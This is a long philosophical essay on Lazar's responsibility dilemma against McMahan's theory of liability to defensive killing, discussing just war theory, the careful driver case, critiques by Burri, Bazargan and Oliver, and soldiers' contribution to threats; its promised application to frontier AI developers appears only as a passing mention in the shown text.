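# Lazar's Responsibility Dilemma for Liability to Defensive Killing, and Its Application to Frontier AI Developers

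## What it means to be liable to be killed

The responsibility dilemma is an argument in the ethics of self-defence and war about whom people may kill to protect others. Seth Lazar (2010) directed it at Jeff McMahan, the most prominent critic of traditional just war theory, in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*. McMahan holds that a person can lose the right not to be killed by being morally responsible for an unjustified threat to someone else, even when nobody could blame that person for it. Lazar questions how much responsibility this takes. If a little is enough, most adult civilians in a country that fights an unjust war become permissible targets. If it takes a lot, so many of that country's soldiers keep their right to life that nobody could fight even a justified war without violating rights. McMahan's account covers risky activity in general, so it also has implications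 for people outside war, including the developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems.

Everyone starts with a right not to be killed. Killing someone who still holds that right wrongs them, though the killing can be justified. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, mentions killing an innocent person to avert a disaster. Philosophers call this kind of justification a lesser-evil justification, because a much greater good overrides the victim's right. The victim has done nothing to lose the right and still has a complaint. Christian Barry (2011), in *A challenge to the reigning theory of the just war*, a review of McMahan's 2009 book *Killing in War*, adds that the victim would have a claim to compensation.

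A second kind of justification applies when the person has lost the right through his or her own conduct. Such a person is liable to be killed, which means that a necessary and proportionate killing in defence of others would not wrong him or her. (People can also waive the right by consenting, but that plays little part in the debate.)

The difference between the two justifications matters in war. On McMahan's view, as Lazar reports it, the right against intentional killing is close to absolute, and even the goods at stake in a war seldom override it. The right against foreseen but unintended killing, such as the death of someone who lives beside a military target, is more easily overridden. An army with a just cause can therefore justify some unintended deaths by the good it achieves, but it can usually justify killing people intentionally only if they are liable to be killed.

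### The traditional doctrine and McMahan's objection

Michael Walzer gave the traditional answer its best-known modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In this tradition "innocent" means harmless, a sense that goes back to the Latin *nocentes*, those who injure. On this view, soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they endanger other people, while ordinary civilians, who endanger nobody, keep that right. Soldiers on both sides may therefore kill each other, whichever side was justified in going to war. Walzer called this the moral equality of soldiers, though it is now usually called the moral equality of combatants.

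The doctrine separates the question of whether a war is justified from how soldiers may fight it. A just combatant is a soldier whose side was justified in going to war, and an unjust combatant is one whose side was not. On Walzer's view, an unjust combatant does no wrong merely by fighting, as long as he follows the rules and spares civilians. Lazar points out that much depends on this view. It explains why soldiers may attack soldiers and not civilians, and it makes national defence compatible with the rights of the individuals who die in it. It also gives governments laws of war that they can all accept, since nearly every government believes its own cause is just.

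McMahan's main objection is that nobody accepts the same reasoning outside war. Suppose a police officer starts shooting at a murderer because nothing else will stop him from killing more people. The officer is now dangerous to the murderer, but the murderer gains no right to shoot back. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, observes that Walzer himself says a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence. Walzer thought soldiers differed from robbers because states coerce, deceive and indoctrinate them, and because fighting becomes a legal obligation and a patriotic duty. McMahan replies that these facts are at best excuses, which remove blame from the person who acts but do not make the act permissible or weaken the victim's rights. A just combatant who resists an invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, so an invader who kills him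 wrongs him, even if the invader's mistake is understandable.

The start of a war is another problem for the view that people lose their right to life by endangering others. Soldiers who launch an unjust surprise attack on an army at rest kill people who threaten nobody at that moment, so on this view the victims still have that right. McMahan argues that it does not help to count the victims as dangerous on the grounds that they would fight back if attacked, since many civilians would too.

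In *Innocence, Self-Defense and Killing in War* (1994), McMahan argued that the laws of war should go on treating both sides alike, even though he thinks they are not morally equal, because no impartial institution could sort guilty soldiers from innocent ones, and because armies that feared punishment would refuse to surrender. His moral claim is about what a conscientious soldier may do. Lazar finds McMahan's attack on the moral equality of combatants persuasive, but he disagrees with McMahan's replacement for that doctrine.

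### The responsibility account

McMahan arrives at that replacement with a science-fiction case. A villain drugs and kidnaps a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that irresistibly directs her to kill a particular man. Meanwhile an accident has left the villain bedridden on a respirator, unable to call her off. The man can save himself either by shooting the woman or by driving away in the villain's electric car, which will run only on the battery that powers the respirator. McMahan judges that if the man is to kill one of them, he must kill the villain. The woman poses the threat but is not responsible for it, so she has the same moral status as a bystander. The villain is responsible for the whole situation, though he no longer poses any threat. Posing a threat is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. One result is that the man may not kill the woman even if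 he has no other escape, which McMahan admits is contrary to common sense.

The view that moral responsibility for an objectively unjustified threat grounds liability is the responsibility account. It comes to four conditions.

1. The person is a responsible agent, with some physical and psychological self-control and the capacity for rational choice. Someone who attacks in a psychotic state may not be.
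2. The person made a voluntary choice. The woman with the implant made none, and neither does a man whom somebody pushes off a cliff onto a sunbather below.
3. The choice contributed to the threat in a way the person could have foreseen. McMahan imagines a man whose mobile phone a villain has secretly rigged, so that pressing "send" will detonate a bomb. The man presses the button freely and is the immediate cause of the explosion, but nobody expects a phone call to endanger anyone, and he is not responsible. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is in a different position, because everyone knows that driving carries some risk to others.
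4. The threat is objectively unjustified: it comes from an act that would be impermissible if the agent knew all the relevant facts.

The standard in the fourth condition is fact-relative, so it depends on all the facts, whether or not the agent could know them. An evidence-relative standard would depend only on the evidence the agent had. The difference matters for soldiers, because one who reasonably believes a convincing lie about his country's cause may have acted well given his evidence but still poses an objectively unjustified threat. A person whose act is justified by the facts keeps his right to life, even if the act harms innocent people. In McMahan's example, a pilot in a just war bombs an important military facility, knowing that the blast will also kill some civilians across a neutral border. If the bombing is justified, the pilot is not liable.

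The choice must also be causally linked to the threat in the right way, but McMahan does not try to say what the right way is. He thinks it obvious that a woman who gives birth to a future murderer is not liable to be killed, even though she contributes to his crimes and could have foreseen a tiny chance of them. By contrast, an official whose specious legal arguments allow a state to torture suspects shares responsibility for the torture, although someone else carries it out. McMahan says that the causal link is of the right sort in the official's case but not in the mother's. Since the official's case shows that people who never touch a weapon can be liable, the missing explanation matters a good deal for judging whether taxpayers, voters and munitions workers are liable.

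A person can meet all four conditions without having done anything blameworthy. Lazar calls this minimal kind of responsibility agent-responsibility. A person is culpable if they are both responsible and to blame, and excuses, mainly duress and reasonable ignorance, can remove culpability. Lazar illustrates the difference with a man who loses his job, blames his former boss, and attacks him with a weapon bought legally from a gunsmith who knew nothing of his plans. The attacker is culpable, since he is a responsible agent with no plausible excuse. The gunsmith is blameless, because she could not have predicted what this customer would do. She is still agent-responsible for the attack, because she chose to make the sale, the sale contributed to the threat, and anyone who sells weapons knows that some buyers may misuse them.

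In a footnote, Lazar draws the uncomfortable conclusion that McMahan's theory would permit the boss to use the gunsmith as a shield if he could save himself no other way. The example is Lazar's, and McMahan could perhaps answer that a lawful sale, like a birth, is the wrong sort of causal link to make someone liable. But he would then have to explain which sorts do, and his explanation would have to leave the official liable.

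### What liability permits

Saying that someone is liable to be killed is a much weaker claim than saying that he deserves to die. If a person deserves harm, there is a reason to inflict it even when everyone could go unharmed. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, explains that liability gives no such reason. It determines only who should bear a harm that somebody has to bear, so if the threat passes, there is no longer any ground for harming the person responsible for it.

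An attacker is liable only to the harm that will stop his own attack. He does not become, in McMahan's words, "fair game for any sort of violence", by anyone, at any time and for any purpose. In the 2005 article, McMahan considers whether a would-be murderer with an empty gun, who endangers nobody, might be liable because of the attempt alone. He finds the idea appealing, but he worries that if liability did not depend on a real threat, nothing would limit the purposes for which others may kill the liable person, and that these might include harvesting his organs. In the end he keeps the requirement that a liable person be causally responsible for an actual threat. Barry notes that even when the target is liable, an attack may still be wrong because of the harm it would do to third parties.

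Necessity and proportionality limit what defenders may do to a liable person. Necessity requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat. If disabling an attacker would stop him as effectively as killing him, the defender must disable him. McMahan makes necessity a condition of liability itself. According to Tadros (2012), in *Duty and Liability*, the conditions for liability to be killed in *Killing in War* include responsibility for the threat and the necessity and proportionality of the killing. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, concludes that a person whose death would do nothing to avert the threat cannot be liable, even if he has culpably supported an unjust war. Liability therefore depends on circumstances as well as conduct, and a person who is liable while killing him would save a life can stop being liable a minute later, when it no longer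 would.

Narrow proportionality is the requirement that harm to a liable person fit both the threat averted and that person's degree of responsibility. (Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable.) Lazar illustrates it with a theft, on McMahan's assumption that defending property is relevantly like defending oneself. A man is reaching for a woman's precious vase. She can break a bottle over his head, which is certain to work and leaves her unharmed. She can tackle him, which is also certain to work and hurts him less, but bruises her. Or she can kick him in the shins, which hurts him least but may fail. If the man is a culpable thief, she may use the bottle. If he is merely agent-responsible, perhaps because he reasonably believes the vase is his, she should either kick him and accept the lower chance of success or tackle him and accept the bruises.

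Low responsibility thus reduces what a defender may do, and it can oblige her to bear part of the harm herself. A problem arises when the harm can't be divided because one of two people will die. McMahan thinks that even a very slight difference in responsibility can then determine which of them it should be. His opponents doubt that so small a difference can justify killing one rather than the other. They have stronger doubts about war, where he relies on narrow proportionality to protect most civilians from attack.

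### From culpability to agent-responsibility

In 1994 McMahan still held that culpability was the ground of liability, so blameless people could not be liable. He argued that when a person's culpable action has made it inevitable that someone will suffer, justice favours protecting the innocent at the expense of the guilty. This explains well why a victim may kill a murderous attacker, but not why, as most people think, she may also kill an innocent one, such as a man who reasonably but wrongly takes her for a dangerous criminal. McMahan looked for a morally important difference between an innocent attacker and an innocent bystander, whom she may not kill to save herself, but found none that fully convinced him.

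McMahan gave several reasons to think that many unjust combatants are morally innocent. Governments keep their reasons for war secret and often lie about them. Armies train recruits to obey without reflection, and some states force them to serve. Even specialists disagree about what makes a cause just. If just combatants may not kill innocent attackers, and cannot tell them from culpable ones, they may not fight. This conclusion leads to contingent pacifism, the view that a just war is possible in principle but that any war people could actually fight would violate someone's rights.

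McMahan tried to solve this problem with a presumption of guilt. Few soldiers have a complete excuse, so perhaps a just combatant may presume that the enemy he faces is at least somewhat to blame. But McMahan saw that the presumption could fail for whole armies. He cited the Iraqi conscripts of the 1991 Gulf War, who surrendered eagerly and most of whom the regime had forced into service. He also saw that armies and civilian populations both include guilty and innocent people, so an argument that permits attacks on armies despite the innocent people in them may also permit attacks on civilian populations. McMahan had therefore raised both halves of Lazar's dilemma against his own view in print by 1994, and he listed them among the problems he had been unable to solve.

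By 2004 McMahan had given up the requirement of culpability. He now used "responsibility" in a sense that implied no blame, and concluded that virtually all unjust combatants were legitimate targets. The following year he argued from fairness. Someone who chooses to do a risky thing for his own ends puts other people at a small risk. If he is unlucky, and either he or a person who took no such risk must die, it is fairer that the risk-taker die. McMahan described the difference between the two people as "of comparatively slight moral significance", but held that it was enough to decide who should die when the harm could not be shared.

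Lazar believes that the threat of contingent pacifism drove this change. He may be right about the motive, but the 2005 article relies mostly on cases of individual self-defence, and whether its argument succeeds depends on those cases, whatever prompted it. *Killing in War* gives more support to Lazar's suspicion. McMahan maintains there that agent-responsibility is sufficient for liability, yet by Lazar's count he spends more than a quarter of the book rebutting excuses for unjust combatants, and he insists that an overwhelming majority of them are culpable to some degree. If blameless responsibility were plainly enough, he would hardly need to show that so many soldiers are to blame. Barry wonders whether the position is an unstable compromise, open to objection both from those who think that only blame can justify lethal force and from those who think that contributing to a threat can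 be enough without any responsibility.

### The dilemma

The liability threshold is the degree of responsibility at which a person becomes liable to be killed. If the threshold is high enough to protect ordinary civilians on the unjust side, it also protects the many soldiers on that side who are no more responsible than those civilians. Just combatants cannot tell which soldiers these are, so the result is contingent pacifism. If the threshold is low enough to make all those soldiers liable, it also makes most adult civilians on the unjust side permissible targets, which is the total war objection. McMahan wants a threshold that makes the soldiers liable but not the civilians, and Lazar argues that there is none.

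For the first half of his argument, Lazar claims only that a "non-negligible number" of unjust combatants fall below a high threshold, not that most do. Artillery crews and pilots fire at coordinates, and soldiers at close quarters barely have time to establish that a figure is hostile, let alone why he came to fight. So if even a minority of soldiers are not liable, and they are scattered through an army and indistinguishable from the rest, the other side will intentionally kill people who have kept their right to life. In his 2011 reply, McMahan described Lazar as claiming that most unjust combatants contribute little or nothing to the threats their side poses. The 2010 article makes the weaker claim, so showing that most unjust combatants are liable would not refute it.

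## Whether taking a small, permissible risk makes a person liable

A low liability threshold is defensible only if a person can lose the right not to be killed by being agent-responsible, even without being blameworthy. War is a poor test of that claim, because orders, propaganda and the stakes all affect how we judge soldiers. McMahan and his critics have mostly debated it using the everyday example of a careful driver whose car is about to kill someone. If she is not liable, a low threshold is mistaken regardless of what it implies about civilians.

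### The driver and the homeowner

In McMahan's example, a woman keeps her car in good repair and always drives carefully. While she is driving to the cinema, the car goes out of control through no fault of hers and veers towards a pedestrian. The car will kill him unless he throws a grenade at it, which will kill her. McMahan holds that the driver is liable to be killed.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a case that looks similar. A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. Tonight, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, flipping the switch will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house and kill his neighbour, who can stop him only by killing him first. Defenders of the responsibility account say the homeowner is not liable. Yet he and the driver both act voluntarily, neither is to blame, and each is about to kill someone who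 has done nothing wrong.

In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri (2020) bases her criticism of the account on this pair of cases. She uses the homeowner instead of McMahan's rigged phone because the phone case involves a villain, whose role may influence our judgment of the caller.

Michael Otsuka, who has defended a version of the responsibility account since 1994, separates the cases much as McMahan does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), he holds that people are responsible only if they know that what they are doing is dangerous. The driver knows that driving is dangerous, but the homeowner has no idea that his light switch is.

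McMahan does not rely much on these verdicts, so his argument for them matters more. He admits that most people have "only weak or doubtful intuitions" about the driver, so we need a theory to work out what to think about her.

### McMahan's argument from fairness

The argument has five steps.

1. Either the driver or the pedestrian will die, and nobody can divide that harm between them.
2. The driver chose to set "a couple of tons of steel" moving for her own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk of killing someone.
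3. The pedestrian imposed no comparable risk on her.
4. When a risk turns into a threat, it is fairer for the person who imposed it to bear the harm than for the victim to bear it.
5. Because the harm is indivisible, even this slight difference between the two people settles who bears all of it.

McMahan compares his view to strict liability in tort, the law of compensation for injuries. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took every precaution, rather than only when they were careless or worse. McMahan concedes that tort law would not hold the careful driver strictly liable if she merely injured the pedestrian. He thinks justice favours making her pay, but that the law must also consider the other effects of such a rule. The comparison is still awkward for him, because on his account the driver may be killed to prevent a death she would cause blamelessly,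 even though a court would not make her pay for a broken leg she caused just as blamelessly.

A good reason for driving makes no difference to liability on McMahan's account. An ambulance driver takes risks that other people want her to take, and many would hesitate to say that a pedestrian may blow up her vehicle to defend himself. McMahan replies that reaching the scene of an accident is not important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian on the way, so her driving is objectively unjustified too. He also sees no principled place to draw a line between her and the film-goer, since between them are people driving a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet, or themselves to a philosophy colloquium to give a paper.

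Oliver (2018) takes a different view of the ambulance driver in *Liability and Culpability*, a thesis that McMahan co-supervised. He thinks the driver is plainly responsible for the harm she foreseeably risks, but not liable for it, because she took the risk for a good moral reason. If he is right, agent-responsibility is not sufficient for liability, and the agent's reasons also matter.

### Lazar's objections

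Lazar argued against the view in a 2009 article on self-defence, a year before his paper on war. He considers two arguments for grounding liability in agent-responsibility. The Risk Argument appeals to the risk that a person like the driver imposes, and the Responsibility Argument appeals to her responsibility for the threat. Lazar concludes that the Risk Argument fails and that the Responsibility Argument reduces to it, so the second argument provides no independent support.

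McMahan's only reason for counting the driver as responsible, but not the man with the rigged phone, is that people know driving is risky. Calling her responsible therefore means little more than that she knowingly took a small risk and it turned out badly.

Lazar's main objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that doing something foreseeably risky and then having bizarre bad luck is not significant enough to override the weighty constraint on killing. The driver did the same thing as every other careful driver who got home safely that evening.

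McMahan can answer that nobody is treating death as a fitting response to careful driving. Somebody has to die, and the driver's choice to drive only settles who it should be when other things are equal. But it is doubtful that other things are equal, because the pedestrian can save himself only by deliberately killing the driver with the grenade. Most people think that killing one person to save another needs a much stronger justification than letting the other die. Oliver similarly says that if the driver is only slightly more responsible than the pedestrian, this difference hardly seems enough to overcome the distinction between deliberately killing one of them and allowing the other to die.

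Lazar also objects that the pedestrian, like the driver, made a choice. He decided to walk beside a road, where he could have foreseen that a car might go out of control. Lazar asks why, if both people are partly responsible for a situation in which one of them must die, it should be the driver who dies when they could toss a coin.

McMahan had already granted in 2005 that the pedestrian could have avoided the accident by staying at home. He said that the driver's liability depends on her having put another person at risk, which the pedestrian did not do, and not on whether she alone could have avoided the accident.

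Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, changes the example to remove the pedestrian's share of responsibility. Suppose the driver is passing through a very poor village with many villagers and hardly any cars. The chance that the driver will hit somebody is then much greater than the chance that a car will hit any particular villager. We can stipulate that the driver's risk is high enough for liability, while the risk that each villager takes by going for a walk is too low to make a villager in the car's path at all responsible for the accident.

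The village case answers the proposal to toss a coin, but only for victims who had little reason to think about traffic, unlike a person walking beside a busy city road. It also doesn't make the driver's choice any weightier, so it doesn't answer the complaint about disproportion.

Bazargan separately addresses part of that complaint, the objection from critics such as Kimberly Ferzan and David Rodin that it is unfair to hold the driver liable when she has met all her moral obligations. Bazargan replies with the case of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. The break-in is justified, but the walker still owes the owner for the broken window and the medical supplies. People can therefore incur costs through entirely permissible conduct.

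The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that permissible conduct shields a person from every kind of liability. But the walker owes only the price of a window, and it would take a further argument to show that someone who takes a permissible risk can be liable to be killed. Bazargan does not offer one. On his reading of narrow proportionality, the driver is not responsible enough to be liable to be killed. He calls the view that any responsibility for a lethal threat is enough "draconian". He would still permit the pedestrian to kill the driver, but as the lesser evil.

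Oliver discusses an argument for the harsher verdict, based on a thought experiment by Ketan Ramakrishnan. In it, people can buy a device, the Internalizer, at a fairly low price. When a risk the owner has imposed on someone else is about to cause harm, the device harms the owner instead. Oliver thinks it would surely be selfish to refuse to use one. If we would be obliged to use it, we can hardly object today when a pedestrian shifts the harm back to us by other means.

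The device means that any car journey might end in the driver's death instead of someone else's, and whether drivers must accept that risk is the question in dispute. The argument is persuasive at first because the device sounds like a minor expense.

Oliver raises another difficulty, about risks that people take on themselves. A spectator at a car race jumps onto the track to get a better photograph, and the next car will kill him unless someone blows it up. McMahan agrees that nobody may kill the driver to save the spectator. But an Internalizer in the car would kill the driver. If the spectator wore one too, he would be the person endangering the driver, so his device would send the harm back to him, and the two devices could pass it back and forth forever. Any rule that makes people bear the harms they risk causing must therefore take account of what their victims did.

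Responsibility is hard to compare in real accidents. Oliver imagines a driver slightly over the speed limit at night and a pedestrian in dark clothes crossing away from the crosswalk. On McMahan's account, a small difference in their responsibility could determine which one may be killed, but it is far from clear how anyone would measure that difference.

Lazar concludes from the argument about drivers that soldiers should not rely on agent-responsibility to ease their consciences about the killing they will do. They need a better theory of self-defence, and without one they must either accept pacifism or find reasons strong enough to override their victims' right to life. But he argues in his thesis, *War and associative duties*, that the most plausible theories of self-defence are the hardest to apply in the chaos of war, and that the easiest to apply are the least defensible.

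### Which harms are foreseeable

The responsibility account requires that the driver could foresee the harm and that the homeowner could not. Burri argues that the account cannot treat them differently on either of two natural readings of "foresee", a problem that arises before any question of fairness.

On what she calls the No-Surprise View, a harm is foreseeable if it would come as no surprise. An accident caused by drunk driving or texting at the wheel surprises nobody. The careful driver, however, would have been astonished to learn that her trip would kill someone, and so would the homeowner. If either had had reason to expect it, they would have been obliged to give up the film or leave the light off, since the benefits are trivial. On this view, then, neither is responsible. The harms it counts as foreseeable are mostly ones we blame people for, which leaves little room for the blameless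 responsibility that the account requires.

On the Conceivability View, a harm is foreseeable if it is possible or conceivable. Everyone knows that well-maintained cars sometimes fail, so the driver is responsible. But it is also conceivable that a light switch will kill a neighbour, so the homeowner is responsible too.

This reading resembles the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility, on which people are responsible for what they bring about through their voluntary actions, whether or not they are at fault. Honoré thought an apology would often be enough when the conduct was not socially undesirable, so this kind of responsibility is a weak basis for killing someone.

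Driving is riskier than switching on a light, so the obvious way to distinguish them is a numerical cut-off, but it can be hard to tell whether an activity exceeds it. Burri considers a cut-off that counts an activity as risky if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming an innocent person. In her example of an experienced owner walking a gentle dog, the risk depends on the breed, the route and the leash, and no dog owner has such detailed data.

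There may be no correct answer to how risky it is to walk a dog. If the risk is the rate of accidents among similar dog walkers, it depends on which walkers we count as similar. The rate among experienced owners of gentle dogs may be very different for 2018 alone than for 2008 to 2018, and nothing makes one of these groups the right one. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

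Burri's own solution uses duties of care. She proposes that an activity is foreseeably risk-imposing if and only if it is permissible in the evidence-relative sense only for people who take certain precautions. Drivers must learn to drive, slow down in bad weather and stay off the road when they are sleepy. Nobody has comparable duties when turning on a light. We impose such duties because we have learned that an activity is dangerous and that care reduces the danger without removing it. A driver who knows that she must be careful therefore has reason to believe that some risk will remain.

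Burri adds that people are responsible only for threats that come from the dangers their duties of care are meant to guard against. If the noise of a passing car startles a recovering heart patient on his porch into a heart attack, the motorist is not responsible, because motorists' duties of care are not meant to prevent that kind of accident. People are also not responsible for threats from undiscovered dangers. If breathing in someone's bad breath turned out to cause lung cancer, people who had chatted with their friends before anyone knew this would not be responsible for the resulting deaths.

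The proposal gives the responsibility account the distinction it needs between the driver and the homeowner, without relying on probabilities. It also means that the account covers much of ordinary life. Burri counts dog-walking as risk-imposing, so by this test a careful owner whose gentle dog suddenly attacks a child could be responsible for a lethal threat.

McMahan raises a similar worry. A person with no symptoms may carry a flu virus that could kill someone very old or very young, and critics might say it is absurd to make people liable for living normal lives. If we think people who go out in public owe others some precautions against infection, then going out is risk-imposing by Burri's test, and the worry applies again.

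### Whether fairness favours the pedestrian

Otsuka and Kerah Gordon-Solmon have given the argument from fairness a firmer foundation in luck egalitarianism, a family of theories of distributive justice. Luck egalitarians think it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck, but not necessarily unjust if the difference results from their own choices. At first this seems to help the driver, who has had terrible luck.

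The reply uses Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck and option luck. Someone hit by a meteorite that nobody could have predicted has bad brute luck. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, because he could have declined the gamble. On this view, the driver gambled when she chose to drive, and she cannot reasonably demand that someone else bear the harm when the gamble goes wrong. The homeowner did not gamble, so it would be no fairer for him to die than for his neighbour. Defenders of the account can therefore answer Lazar's complaint that only bad luck separates the driver from other motorists by saying that, even if this is true, it is option luck, and people can fairly bear the consequences of option luck.

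Otsuka also emphasises control. He discusses a resident who shoots at a harmless visitor after reasonably mistaking him for a murderer. In a passage Bazargan quotes, Otsuka writes that it is not unfair for a person with "rational control over such a dangerous activity" to lose immunity if the target turns out to be innocent. That is plausible for someone who fires a gun at another person but, as Bazargan points out, intentional killing is a far greater moral risk than driving, so the example gives less support to the verdict about the driver.

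Even the resident's liability is less certain if she has no acceptable alternative to shooting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which all her evidence indicates that the visitor is about to murder her child, so she may be morally required to shoot. Gamblers can normally choose not to gamble, and it seems unfair for her to lose her right to life by doing what her evidence indicates is her duty.

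Burri develops this point about alternatives, which Otsuka and Gordon-Solmon also discuss. She grants that luck egalitarians are right about justice but argues that their theory still does not generally favour the pedestrian. She fills in the original case by supposing that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, dislikes the risks of driving, and thinks twice before leaving the house. The pedestrian loves walking and cycling and has no driving licence. If the driver gave up her car, she would be much worse off than he is, so she could not reasonably have declined the gamble of driving. Luck egalitarians hold people to the results of their choices only when everyone has equally valuable options, and the driver and the pedestrian do not.

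Burri next imagines a society in which everyone has the same abilities, preferences and options, and drives about as often as everyone else. The pedestrian in danger also drives, so he can no longer complain that the driver took a risk and he did not. He can only say that her trip happened to go wrong, and the homeowner's neighbour could say the same about the light switch.

McMahan discusses a related case in which the runaway car threatens a second driver. Both drivers have imposed the same sort of risk, but he thinks only the one whose car is out of control is liable, and he accepts that luck can make this difference. He could reply to Burri that luck affects liability only among people who have taken a risk, and that the homeowner took none. The homeowner would then not be liable, but this reply gives up the third step of the original argument, since the intended victim is now someone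 who imposes just as much risk on others.

Burri's most general objection is that a commitment to holding people responsible for their choices does not determine what the consequences of those choices should be. A society with equal opportunities could make drivers bear all the costs of driving, or it could leave the costs of careful driving with whoever incurs them, including pedestrians. The second rule makes walking a slightly worse option and driving a slightly better one. As long as everyone knows the rule and can reasonably avoid the gambles it creates, luck egalitarians have no reason to think either rule less just.

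The choice between the rules must rest on something besides responsibility, and Burri suggests that it might be the general welfare. Making drivers bear the costs would discourage needless journeys. But allowing people to defend themselves against careful drivers could have bad effects. Burri (2021), in *Defensive Liability*, reads Lazar as coming close to suggesting that far more unjustified harm might occur if pedestrians carried grenades and used them whenever they judged that a car threatened their lives.

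Burri concludes that fairness supports the driver's liability only if five conditions hold. People must have substantive equality of opportunity and be able to reasonably avoid risky activities. Everyone must know that those who impose risks are expected to absorb any unjustified harm that results. Independent moral reasons must support such a rule. And people must differ enough in their behaviour that they are not all imposing the same risks on one another. She thinks these conditions do not generally hold in the actual world. Common knowledge is especially hard to achieve, since hardly anyone who drives to the cinema understands that they could lose their right to life because of an accident.

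A defender of the account might say that philosophical examples leave out such details on purpose, and that we should assume other things are equal. Burri replies that readers fill in missing details with what is normal, and equal opportunity is not normal. Burri also argues that liability does not seem to vary with social circumstances as distributive justice does. If the pedestrian were eighty-five and had had a life full of opportunities, and the driver were thirty and only now escaping the effects of a severely disadvantaged childhood, distributive justice might favour saving the driver. But a man who attacks someone planting vegetables is liable to defensive harm even if the gardener has done horrible things in the past and deserves to suffer more than the attacker does. Liability seems to depend on what is happening between the two people, not on how well either one's life has gone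 overall.

Burri takes this to show that liability is a matter of enforcing rights. She thinks McMahan's conditions for liability could still be correct on that basis, and notes that his 2005 article left open which framework best supports them. But he would then have to do without the argument from fairness, and explain why careful driving that goes wrong violates the pedestrian's right while flipping the light switch would not violate the neighbour's. Defenders of a responsibility requirement disagree even about the driver. Jonathan Quong holds that the driver keeps her right to life, while Helen Frowe disputes his reasons. Burri suspects that culpability is what makes people liable, in which case the driver is not liable.

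## Why many soldiers on the unjust side are barely responsible

The objections to killing the careful driver are all objections to a low liability threshold. Under a high threshold she would not be liable to be killed, but neither would any soldier who bears as little responsibility as she does. In the first half of his 2010 argument, Lazar tries to show that the unjust side in most wars has many such soldiers. Some contribute very little to the threat their side poses, and others have a good excuse for what they contribute. Lazar thinks the excuses matter more.

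### Soldiers who contribute little

Lazar distinguishes micro-threats, which are threats to particular people such as the soldiers in a trench under fire, from macro-threats, which are the overall threats that states pose to their enemies. He argues that many unjust combatants add little to either.

Some soldiers are useless in combat because they are frightened, disgusted, inept, or opposed to killing on principle. Cooks, medics, mechanics and engineers support those who kill but do not normally kill anyone themselves. Lazar's example is a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, which has a crew of over 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft and about ten main weapons, so very few of the crew can be directly responsible for a threat to anyone in particular. Other soldiers pose no immediate threat when they are attacked, such as reservists who have not reached the front, a company withdrawing after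 its tour of duty, or men asleep in their barracks.

McMahan replied in 2011 that a soldier can be liable because of the risk he creates, even if he never harms anyone. Almost everyone who goes armed into a war zone would kill enemy soldiers rather than let himself or his comrades die. Whether he ever has to kill is largely luck, but the chance that he will is significant, so he raises the risk that innocent people will die. The carrier's planes could not fly or get within range of their targets without the support crew, and most support troops also have combat training.

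This works well for the rifleman who happens never to need his rifle, and for the soldier asleep in his barracks. It works less well for the aircraft carrier's cooks, because Lazar's claim is about what each person contributes. The planes need a crew, but they would fly just as well with one cook fewer. It also doesn't cover a soldier who has privately decided never to shoot anyone.

McMahan has two further arguments about soldiers like him. The first came from Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe, who suggested to Lazar that harmless soldiers draw fire away from their more effective comrades. Lazar finds this circular, because such a soldier contributes to the threat only if the other side shoots at him, and his contribution is then supposed to justify the shooting. The argument would also count any civilian who happened to be near a target as a contributor. McMahan still thinks the point is important,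 since decoys force combatants on the just side to disperse their fire.

McMahan's other argument is that a soldier in uniform in a war zone is responsible for looking dangerous. He compares the soldier to a practical joker who pretends to be about to commit murder. If the victim of the joke has a gun and is about to shoot the joker, a bystander who knows it is a joke may not kill the victim to save the joker. McMahan revised his account to fit this verdict. In *Killing in War* he had accepted that a just combatant who kills a harmless enemy by reasonable mistake could become liable, but he now thinks this is false.

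The joker, however, is badly at fault, while a frightened conscript may not be. Lazar had already considered a version of this argument in 2010. He wrote that both soldiers chose to be on the battlefield, so both are agent-responsible for the misunderstanding, and only culpability on one side could distinguish them. McMahan thinks the person who appears dangerous bears significantly more of the responsibility, but his example does not show that this would still be true if the joker were not at fault.

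### Marshall's figures

Lazar's evidence about ineffective soldiers comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who interviewed troops for the US Army during the Second World War. Lazar reports that Marshall found only 15 to 25 percent of Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons did so. But Marshall's book *Men Against Fire* (1947) was about Americans. According to American Heritage, he asserted that no more than a fifth of the soldiers in any American infantry unit in combat, and generally as few as 15 percent, ever fired.

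Lazar acknowledges that critics have attacked Marshall's methods, but says other writers support the basic finding. One is Dave Grossman, a military psychologist whose book *On Killing* argues that people have a natural aversion to killing.

Criticism of Marshall is now severe. In *SLAM-Fest*, a podcast discussion for the US Army War College, Ford, Engen and colleagues (2021) disagree about his value as a writer. Robert Engen, a historian of wartime infantry, says there is no evidence that Marshall collected statistics, and thinks the ratio was at best an impression. Engen retells a story from Marshall's memoirs about the fighting on Makin Island in 1943, where Marshall's overwhelming sense was that the soldiers were shooting too much. Marshall chose to play this down because he believed the real problem was soldiers who did not shoot enough.

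Engen also studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed within a few weeks of leaving combat. *Against A Noble Lie*, a review of his book *Canadians Under Fire*, quotes his main finding from 161 of them: no officer complained that his men fired too little, and officers worried more that their men fired too much. An officer might not notice a few men holding back, but he would probably notice if four out of five did.

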